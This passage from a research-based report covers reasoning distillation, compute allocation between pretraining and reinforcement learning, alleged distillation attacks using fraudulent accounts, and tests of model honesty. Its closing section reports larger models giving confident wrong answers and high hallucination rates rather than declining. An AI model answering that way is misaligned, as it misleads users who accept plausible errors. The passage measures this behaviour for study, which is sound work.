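| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
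| 1,000 chosen by the full method | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Careful selection worked nearly as well as using the whole pool and took about 1/56 of the GPU time. But the team's 95% interval for the AIME difference between the last two rows runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit from more data.

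The team also made the model reason longer by blocking its attempt to stop and adding the word "Wait". This raised the AIME score to 56.7, a gain of two problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the apparent link between longer reasoning and higher scores came mainly from tests in which the researchers cut the reasoning short, and that the link also appeared in models that had not been distilled. This weakens the team's claims about thinking time but doesn't affect the gain from fine-tuning.

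Results from other 32-billion-parameter models suggest that distillation can achieve more than it does with 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list two models trained on 17,000 examples each: Sky-T1, whose teacher was a preview version of QwQ, scored 43.3 on AIME, and Bespoke-32B, whose teacher was R1, scored 63.3. DeepSeek's own student model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6. The developers used different questions and teachers, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

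Guha and colleagues studied data more systematically, in over 1,000 experiments. In most of them they built a dataset of 31,600 examples by one method, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of maths, programming and science. The choice of questions made a big difference. The best source of programming questions gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Mixing the two best sources gave an average of 41.3, but mixing sixteen for more variety lowered it to 36.4. Choosing difficult questions, or ones that drew long answers, also helped. Collecting 16 solutions to each question was also an easy way to enlarge the dataset.

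Removing wrong solutions didn't help. A student trained on maths solutions checked by a GPT model averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 for one trained on a random selection of the same size. In an earlier version of the project, checking raised a 32-billion-parameter student's average by 2.4 points but lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's by 3.1. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 dataset were correct, yet the student trained on it still improved greatly. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain mostly sound steps, and discarding it may remove one of the harder problems. The reinforcement learning that produces a teacher like R1 still needs checkable answers, even if the student's data needs less checking.

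The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples. The table compares it with the project's earlier datasets, all used to train 7-billion-parameter students. Guha and colleagues didn't use AIME 2025 when designing the data.

| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3, part | 100,000 | 41.0 |
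| OpenThoughts3, all | 1.2 million | 53.3 |

The selection and number of examples both mattered. Training on a hundred thousand examples made by the new method gave slightly better results than training on a million made by the old one, and using twelve times as many added another 12 points. The s1 result is compatible with this if a strong 32-billion-parameter model can learn to reason at length from a few examples, and if much of the further gain requires far more than 59,000 examples.

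Comparisons between projects are less reliable. The finished student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored an average of 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on twelve tests. Its lead on GPQA Diamond was 20.5 points, based on the score of 33.2 that Guha and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had reported 49.1, which would reduce the lead to under 5 points.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

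Developers also use distillation during pretraining, by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on web text. They fitted a formula for the student's loss on ordinary text:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

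L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary pretraining with the same number of parameters and tokens. The other symbols are positive constants. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

Everything after L_T measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The last bracket resembles the Chinchilla formula, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to reproduce. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

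A better teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and that a student's loss is higher than theirs by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 respectively. The student's loss would be 2.70, 2.60 and 2.65. The third teacher's loss is 0.20 lower than the second's, but the student falls short of it by 0.25 more, so the student ends up 0.05 worse. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues argue that it depends on how well the student can learn, given both its size and its training. A larger student, or one that trains on more tokens, can therefore make use of a better teacher.

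Distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary pretraining when the student had a modest amount of data or compute. With enough of either, ordinary pretraining caught up or did better, though larger students needed more before this happened. Distillation also made sense only if a teacher already existed or had further uses, because training one takes so much compute. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Calculating a 7-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for those tokens takes another 2.8 × 10²⁰, and training the teacher at 20 tokens per parameter takes 5.9 × 10²¹. With that much compute in total, the developer could instead pretrain the small model on about a trillion tokens.

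These results concern loss on web text, so they don't directly predict which model will teach reasoning best. But Guha and colleagues found something similar. Students of QwQ-32B did better than students of R1, by 1.9 points with programming data and 2.6 with maths data. Yet R1 itself scored higher than QwQ on several of the tests, by 23 points on one. QwQ and the student both belong to the Qwen family, which may have made QwQ's solutions easier to learn from. The team didn't test whether a capacity gap was the cause.

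A developer shouldn't conclude that weak teachers are generally better. A third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced students that scored about 14 points lower on average than QwQ's. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) criticises earlier studies for comparing teachers without checking whether the student had improved at all. It recommends checking that first, then choosing the better teacher if the available ones differ substantially in performance.

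### What distilled students lack

Students learn reasoning from a teacher more easily than they learn facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) separated the two in a controlled experiment. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The researchers first taught four small models a set of facts and how to link them in chains. They then trained one teacher on additional facts, one on the harder skill of combining the original facts in branching trees, and one on both.

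In the version based on Qwen3-4B, one teacher knew all the additional facts but solved only 0.6% of new trees, while another solved every tree but knew none of the facts. The students learned the skill but not the facts, probably because a student rarely writes a fact it has never seen, which gives the teacher little chance to reinforce it.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found a related trade-off between reasoning and factual recall when a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned from a teacher's probabilities. Moderate distillation during pretraining could improve both. During midtraining, standard distillation improved reasoning, but recall was worse than with ordinary next-token training. The teachers, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters, knew more facts than the student, so a lack of knowledge in the teachers can't explain the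 worse recall. A modified method reduced the trade-off, which suggests that distillation doesn't inevitably cause it.

The gains can also be narrow. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to summarise and classify articles. When summaries were checked for how well they reflected the article, the student of a reasoning model scored 76.2, while the student of a non-reasoning model of the same size scored 57.0. The reasoning teacher gave no such advantage on the other tasks. The best classifier learned from a much larger teacher and extra synthetic examples.

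Even the R1 dataset, which was also used to train the distilled students, is fairly specialised. Maths and programming make up 75% of it, and nearly all the samples are single exchanges, which DeepSeek says may limit R1's ability to hold longer conversations.

How well distilled models handle unfamiliar problems depends on how unfamiliar the problems are. Fine-tuning raised OpenThinker3-7B's score from 2.0 to 42.7 on a February 2025 maths contest that Guha and colleagues had kept out of their design process, so the model hadn't simply memorised solutions. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2, and more data didn't help. The drop could be chance, and the questions may be too hard for any model of this size to improve much. Still, getting better at contest maths evidently didn't improve the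 model's general expertise.

### Disputes over copying

Distilling a competitor's model can save a developer much of the cost of training its own teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which leading developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors breaking its terms of service and warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

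In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say DeepSeek targeted American models' reasoning to train R1 and V3. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Companies can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to prevent than direct collection.

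If the agencies are right, some of the reasoning distilled from R1 came originally from American models, and the cost of training R1 understates the resources that went into it. But copying is unlikely to explain all of R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with rewards for correct answers and the right format, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 during that training. The base model's pretraining data might have included other models' outputs, but the score rose after pretraining.

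Nobody has published an estimate of how much these companies gained. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Sixteen million exchanges are about 20 times the number of samples in the R1 dataset, easily enough to matter, but we can't tell from the count how many a company used for training or what its models would have scored without them.

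### Why imitation looked so weak in 2023

The False Promise study found that broad imitation of ChatGPT improved a model's style much more than its abilities. Later results contradict this finding less than they seem to, because the data, base models and tests were all different.

The 2023 conversations covered whatever people had asked ChatGPT, and few showed in detail how to solve a difficult problem. Reasoning datasets concentrate on a few skills and show every step. They are closer to the targeted imitation that had worked in the False Promise study, but are much larger. A student that learns to write thousands of tokens before answering also uses more computation per question than the 2023 students did, so part of the improvement comes from longer answers.

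The base models were much stronger too. LLaMA 13B scored 14.5 on GSM8K, a test of school maths, before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.0 on the harder MATH-500 before training on the s1 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that 1,000 examples merely activated the ability, much as LIMA had argued about helpfulness. That may explain why the model improved so quickly, but not why student models kept improving up to a million examples.

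Evidence also supports the advice to invest in better base models. When Guha and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 100,000 examples, the Qwen model scored 54.3 on AIME 2024 and a slightly larger Llama model scored 37.0. Imitation raised Llama's score by 32 points but didn't make up for its weaker start.

Finally, the tests measure different things. AIME requires little factual knowledge, whereas two of the four benchmarks in the False Promise study, MMLU and Natural Questions, depend heavily on it. Distillation was still a poor way to add facts in the 2026 experiments. But the choice of test can't be the whole explanation, because broad imitation also failed to improve GSM8K scores in the False Promise study. A direct test would be to fine-tune the original LLaMA on R1's solutions and Qwen2.5 on the ShareGPT conversations. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the later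 success came from better data and how much from better base models.

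## Budget studies: dividing compute between pretraining and later training

Distillation is cheap only because somebody has already trained the teacher and the student's base model. A developer that pays for every stage itself has to decide how much compute each one gets. The best division follows the same rule as the split between parameters and tokens: move compute between stages until the last unit brings the same improvement in each. If R is the quality of the finished model, and C_pre and C_post are the compute spent on pretraining and on later training, the best division of a fixed total satisfies

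$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial C_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial C_{\text{post}}}.$$

Suppose another 10¹⁸ FLOP of pretraining would raise a test score by 0.4 points, while the same amount of reinforcement learning would raise it by 0.7. The developer should shift compute to reinforcement learning until diminishing returns make the two gains equal. The shares of the budget may still be unequal, with most going to pretraining if its returns fall slowly.

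The rule is hard to apply because the stages aren't independent. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes the model already produces sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99.9% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Better pretraining therefore makes later compute more productive. To find the best division, researchers have to train many combinations of the two stages, which is too expensive with large language models.

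### A chess experiment

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided the expense by using chess. Their models read and write moves as tokens, as a language model does with words. The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on games between people on the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on chess puzzles with written-out lines of possible play, the chess equivalent of a reasoning trace. In reinforcement learning, a model made eight attempts at each puzzle and got a reward only if every move was right.

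The team ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from versions with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations. Pretraining used the usual 6 operations per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning used 10, with 2 to generate an attempt, 2 to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and 6 to learn from it.

Shen and colleagues fitted one formula to all the runs:

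$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20\right).$$

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, L is its pretraining loss, N its parameters, T its pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The first term is the model's accuracy after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which depends only on its pretraining loss:

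$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}.$$

A base model with a loss of 0.50 would reach 24.2%, and one with a loss of 0.49 would reach 27.1%. The other function, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It grew with the number of pretraining tokens and, about half as strongly, with the number of parameters. So longer pretraining gave the model a better start and made it improve faster with reinforcement learning compute.

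Pretraining was the better use of small budgets. Starting reinforcement learning early left more compute for it, but the extra compute didn't make up for the weaker starting model. As budgets grew, further pretraining helped less, and the best share of compute for reinforcement learning increased. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% in the actual runs. When the team also used the formula to choose model size, the best share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

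The equal-return rule explains what these percentages mean. Let h be the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, including its effect on later reinforcement learning. The return on one more FLOP is then proportional to g/C_RL in reinforcement learning and h/C_pre in pretraining. Setting the two equal gives

$$\text{reinforcement learning share} = \frac{g}{g+h}.$$

If ten times more reinforcement learning would add 3 points and ten times more pretraining would add 12 (invented figures), reinforcement learning should get 3/15 of the compute, or 20%. A share of 28% means that a tenfold increase in pretraining adds only about 2.6 times as many points as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The table applies the two fitted shares to round-number budgets and excludes the compute used for fine-tuning.

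| | 50 million parameters | 680 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Share for reinforcement learning | 20% | 28% |
| Pretraining tokens | 2.7 billion | 17.6 billion |
| Tokens of reinforcement learning | 0.4 billion | 4.1 billion |

A developer doesn't need to match these shares exactly, because predicted accuracy is nearly flat near the best share. Applying them to much larger models is riskier. When the team predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models alone, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes. The formula also puts no upper limit on accuracy, so it can't hold for unlimited reinforcement learning.

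The shares would be different if measured in money or time instead of FLOP. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours of GPU time. Even if every attempt had been as long as the settings allowed, each GPU would have averaged only about 10¹³ operations a second, roughly 1% of what the chip can do. Pretraining usually runs much closer to the chip's limit, so reinforcement learning would take up a larger share of a budget measured in GPU hours than of one measured in FLOP.

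The team checked part of the result on language by giving the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Versions with lower pretraining loss again reached higher final accuracy, and those pretrained longer improved faster. This supports the link between pretraining and later training, but the team didn't calculate the best division of compute for language.

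### Why a simpler model gives a different answer

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically how to divide compute between pretraining and later training for a system of single-layer networks. In pretraining, the system learns which features of the data carry useful information. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then train a classifier on those features but can't change them. The classifier gets a label for every decision during fine-tuning, though some labels are wrong, while during reinforcement learning it learns only from sequences in which every decision is right.

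If a reward requires six correct decisions in a row, a classifier that guesses between two options earns it only 1.6% of the time, compared with 26% at 80% accuracy and 74% at 95%. Reinforcement learning therefore starts very slowly, and some fine-tuning beforehand gets the model past this stage. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained OLMo 2 1B on school maths. Without fine-tuning, its reward stayed near zero at first.

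Pretraining took the largest share of compute in this system, as it did in the chess formula, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget and then fell. Part of the reason may be that Patel and colleagues varied how much compute went to fine-tuning, while Shen and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning, so extra compute in the chess formula could go only to pretraining or reinforcement learning. In the mathematical model, longer fine-tuning raises the accuracy that reinforcement learning eventually reaches, so at large budgets it can be worth moving compute from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning.

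The frozen features also set a minimum error that later training cannot reduce. This minimum falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving it takes four times as much data. In the chess models, by contrast, reinforcement learning could change every parameter. Most of the chess runs also ended before accuracy levelled off, so the best share for reinforcement learning might still fall at budgets larger than the team tested.

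The result depends partly on assumptions about the resources each stage needs. Patel and colleagues assumed 1,000 passes through the pretraining data, so each additional example requires much more compute. They didn't count the cost of obtaining labels for fine-tuning. When they made the labels less accurate, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose.

A third answer is that the shares hardly change with the budget. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Pretrain-Fine-tune in Ridge Gradient Descent*, studied ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Training removes errors of different kinds at different speeds, and after a while the slowest kind that affects the result accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. If that error shrinks at a rate of r_p per unit of compute in pretraining and r_f in fine-tuning, the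 best share for pretraining approaches

$$\theta^* = \frac{r_f}{r_p + r_f}.$$

The stage that reduces error more slowly should get more compute. If a unit of compute removes 1% of the slowest-shrinking error in pretraining and 3% in fine-tuning, pretraining should get about 75% of the compute. Apart from a fixed correction, this share stays the same for any budget. It depends on both datasets, so changing the fine-tuning task can change the share that pretraining should get.

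Buna and colleagues judged each division by how closely it reproduced the full change from the pretraining solution to the fine-tuning solution, not by accuracy on new examples. Their formula shows why a slow stage may need more compute, but a language model developer can't directly use it to divide a compute budget. Large networks also learn new features during training, which the regression leaves out.

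### General or specialised training

Later training can also mean more next-token prediction on a narrower kind of text. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted a web dataset into 16 groups by subject. They pretrained one model on everything, copied it 16 times and continued training each copy on one group. A router then assigned each whole text to one copy based on how the text began.

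A token of general pretraining improves the starting point of all 16 copies, while giving each copy one more specialised token costs 16 tokens. If L is the loss added up over all the groups, D is the number of general tokens and D′ is the number of specialised tokens per copy, specialisation starts to pay when

$$16\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial D} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial D'}.$$

This is the equal-return rule, adjusted for how much compute each kind of training uses. But switching to specialised training as soon as it gives the better return isn't always best. A developer with plenty of compute left may gain more by pretraining further, because each copy then starts its long specialised run from a better model. The best switching point depends on the whole budget, so the developer has to plan it in advance.

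For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of about 720 billion tokens, the fitted formula assigned 340 billion tokens, or 47%, to the general stage. For 2.7 billion parameters, the same compute covered roughly 350 billion tokens, and the formula assigned 220 billion of them, or about 63%. At a given model size, a larger budget increased the number of tokens for the general stage but reduced its share of the total. The divided models scored 1.5 to 2% higher on question-answering tests than single models of the same size. The 2.7-billion-parameter version also beat a single 6.7-billion-parameter model by 0.6%, though its 16 copies contain about 43 billion parameters in total.

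Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, found that a much smaller share for pretraining worked best. They trained models to solve Rubik's Cubes of two sizes. In pretraining, a model learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. Fine-tuning taught it to copy the shortest solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving the cube. They divided a pool of about 1.8 million positions between pretraining and fine-tuning, and kept a separate pool for reinforcement learning.

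With five passes through the data, accuracy peaked when pretraining got one eighth of the pool and fell at larger shares, which left too few examples for fine-tuning. On the smaller cube, the model trained with the best division solved about 31% of test positions before reinforcement learning and 68% after. With fewer passes, the best share for pretraining was larger.

One eighth is far below the 72% to 80% in the chess formula, but the two studies divided different things. Gupta and colleagues divided data, and every position in their pool came with a perfect solution that taught the task directly. Developers of language models have far more ordinary text than good worked solutions. Pretraining in the cube experiment also only had to teach the model how moves change the colours. A language model has to learn grammar, facts, code and much else from pretraining, so one eighth would be a poor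 guide for it.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

In the chess study, longer pretraining consistently gave a better model after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, found by fine-tuning versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did about 2% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on several standard benchmarks, and up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval. Its performance was roughly equal to that of a version with half as much pretraining.

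Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only 2 or 3%. They didn't see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the small model. The 1-billion-parameter model in the chess team's language test had at most 200 tokens per parameter, so its steady improvement doesn't contradict the result. But developers now train some models with under 7 billion parameters on 4 to 30 trillion tokens, according to Seto and colleagues. For a 1-billion-parameter model, even the low end of that range is 4,000 tokens per parameter, past the point where the problem appeared.

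To find the cause, the team pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added equal amounts of random noise to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. At first, pretraining improves a model faster than it makes the model fragile, so the fine-tuned version gets better. Eventually the damage grows faster than the improvement, and the fine-tuned version gets worse. This happens earlier in pretraining when the changes to the parameters are larger.

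A year later, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, traced the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. They argue that this leaves the model at a "sharp" point, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot. Springer and colleagues had lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, so the final rate can't be the whole explanation. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which might account for the difference.

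Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at various learning rates. Among versions that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of the damage from fine-tuning without cutting pretraining short. But Springer and colleagues warn that limiting changes to the parameters can also limit what the model learns.

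### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best division also depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers test this by allowing several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

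$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Reinforcement learning could make a model much more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

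Yue and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025. In Shen and colleagues' account of the dispute, Yue's group found that base models matched or beat their reinforcement-learned versions when both had many attempts, and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning the base model already favours. Yuan and colleagues replied that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found both effects, with sudden improvement on some problems and complete failure on others. If Yue's group is right, developers should put more of their compute into pretraining, while Yuan's result supports putting more into reinforcement learning.

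Chess let Shen and colleagues calculate the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The team tested whether training had simply made the model more confident in its old preferences by the same factor everywhere. In one 50-million-parameter model, this explained only about 17% of the overall change in move probabilities.

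That is good evidence against a purely uniform strengthening, but it doesn't settle whether the abilities were new. A move with a probability of 4% will probably turn up within 20 attempts. But the base model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 16,000 attempts, so solving it after training might look like a new ability even though the base model could already make each move. Much of the dispute may depend on how many attempts a model gets before researchers conclude that it can't solve a problem.

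How a developer should divide compute depends on how people will use the model. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which extra pretraining often improved more. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so first-attempt accuracy matters a lot. A developer that can generate many programs or proofs and check them automatically may get more from pretraining.

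Every account in the dispute requires a base model that succeeds at least occasionally. Gupta and colleagues gave one set of models very little fine-tuning and no pretraining. These models solved 0.01% of positions on the smaller cube, and reinforcement learning did not change that rate.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers' published figures are hard to compare because they use different units and count different stages. Seto and colleagues write that developers often spend only about 20% of training time on specialised data, citing SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. But the midtraining and long-document stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 5% of its total tokens. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning.

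In Olmo 3's timetable, the first round of post-training took 16% of the time, and the later round of reinforcement learning raised post-training's share to 39%. But the later round ran on far fewer GPUs, so it used only about a tenth as much GPU time as the base stages.

DeepSeek's figures allow only a rough upper limit on the compute used for later training. Training R1 and R1-Zero took 142,000 GPU hours. If every GPU had sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, this would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15% of the compute used to pretrain their base model. Reinforcement learning rarely comes close to that rate, so the true figure was probably much lower.

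These figures describe how developers divided compute, which may not have been the best division. A later round of reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 much better at safety and following instructions, so reinforcement learning for the first release evidently ended well before it stopped producing useful gains. We can't tell whether the final division was close to the best one without knowing how much the same GPU time would have improved the model in pretraining. The figures also leave out failed runs and small experiments, which can use a lot of compute.

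### When the base model is free

Someone who downloads a base model can spend their whole training budget on later training, because the developer has already paid for pretraining. They only have to decide which base model to use and how to spend that budget.

The main advantage of downloading a model is getting a much better base model. In the chess example with a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, skipping pretraining would free 80% of the compute and allow five times as much reinforcement learning. At 3 points for every tenfold increase, that would add about 2 points. By the fitted formula, a base model with a loss just 0.01 lower, at around 0.50, would add nearly 3 points. A downloaded model may have had thousands of times more pretraining than its user's compute budget would allow.

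The cube experiment also suggests doing as much pretraining as possible when it has its own data and takes nothing away from fine-tuning. More pretraining generally helped in that setting. With the most pretraining, accuracy after reinforcement learning reached 37.7% on the smaller cube, up from almost zero, and 44.4% on a set of easier positions of the larger cube, up from 18.5%.

Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, compared a larger free model directly with more fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, an older language model, to match search queries with relevant passages. With N parameters and U unique training examples, the lowest loss they could reach was approximately

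$$L = 100.3\,N^{-0.161}\,U^{-0.206},$$

and the fine-tuning compute needed to reach it grew as N^0.49 × U^0.92. Compute grew more slowly than model size because larger models needed fewer training steps.

If the compute for fine-tuning is doubled, spending it all on a larger model allows about four times as many parameters and lowers the loss by 20%. Spending it all on data allows about 2.1 times as many examples and lowers the loss by 14%. Fu and Zhan describe increasing model size as about 1.46 times as efficient as adding data. In a direct comparison, a model with 86 million parameters reached a loss of 0.690, while one with 26 million reached 0.720 after training on about twice as many examples. The larger model used 8% more compute.

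According to this formula, a user should always choose the largest model available, but the experiment covered only small search models from one family and left out the compute needed to run the finished model. A 32-billion-parameter model needs over four times as much compute per token as a 7-billion-parameter model, both in use and during reinforcement learning, so the same compute budget allows less than a quarter as many attempts.

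After choosing a base model, the user has to divide the remaining budget between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the mathematical model of Patel and colleagues, the best share for reinforcement learning was larger when the base model was better. The best share for fine-tuning grew with the total budget for the two stages, because longer fine-tuning beforehand raised the accuracy that reinforcement learning could reach.

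For reinforcement learning, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends trying more problems when the budget allows only a few training steps, and making more attempts at each problem as the number of steps grows. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also treats model size and attempt length as part of this decision, and counts the compute needed to score the attempts.

Springer and colleagues' findings suggest that the last version of a free model isn't always the best one to fine-tune. If the developer has released intermediate versions, as Olmo's developer did, a user can fine-tune a few of them on a small sample of data and keep the one that does best.

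## Tests of behaviour: what scale and training stage do for alignment

A better base model gives later training more abilities to build on, but the finished model won't necessarily be more honest or safer. Researchers test honesty and safety separately, for example by asking a model questions it can't answer, or by giving it a goal it could reach by acting unethically. Developers can work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, at any stage of training, so the results of these tests matter for budgets.

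### Knowledge and confident errors

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all now old, on sums, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They marked each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant. Larger models and models with more instruction training got more questions right, but they also avoided fewer questions and often gave a plausible wrong answer where a smaller model had given none. People who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones. Avoidant answers included irrelevant text as well as refusals, so the smaller models weren't necessarily recognising what they didn't know.

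Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks encourage overconfidence because they never penalise a guess. Their own test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

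points from answering, so it should decline whenever p is below 50%.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model that gets 40 questions right and 45 wrong, and declines 15, has a rate of 45/60, or 75%.

The table compares open-weight models of known size, using figures that the testing company Artificial Analysis published as each model came out. The two April results for DeepSeek come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). The last column and V4 Pro's accuracy are calculated from the other published scores.

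| Model | Total parameters | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | 284 billion | 37% | 96% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July | 284 billion | 37% | 84% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 25% | 28% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 33% | 39% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 43% | 94% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 46% | 51% | 28% |

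Size doesn't predict the hallucination rate in this small group. V4 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4 Flash, but in April their rates were only 2 points apart. GLM-5.2 has the least factual knowledge of any model in the table. It also has the lowest hallucination rate, because it attempts only 47% of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

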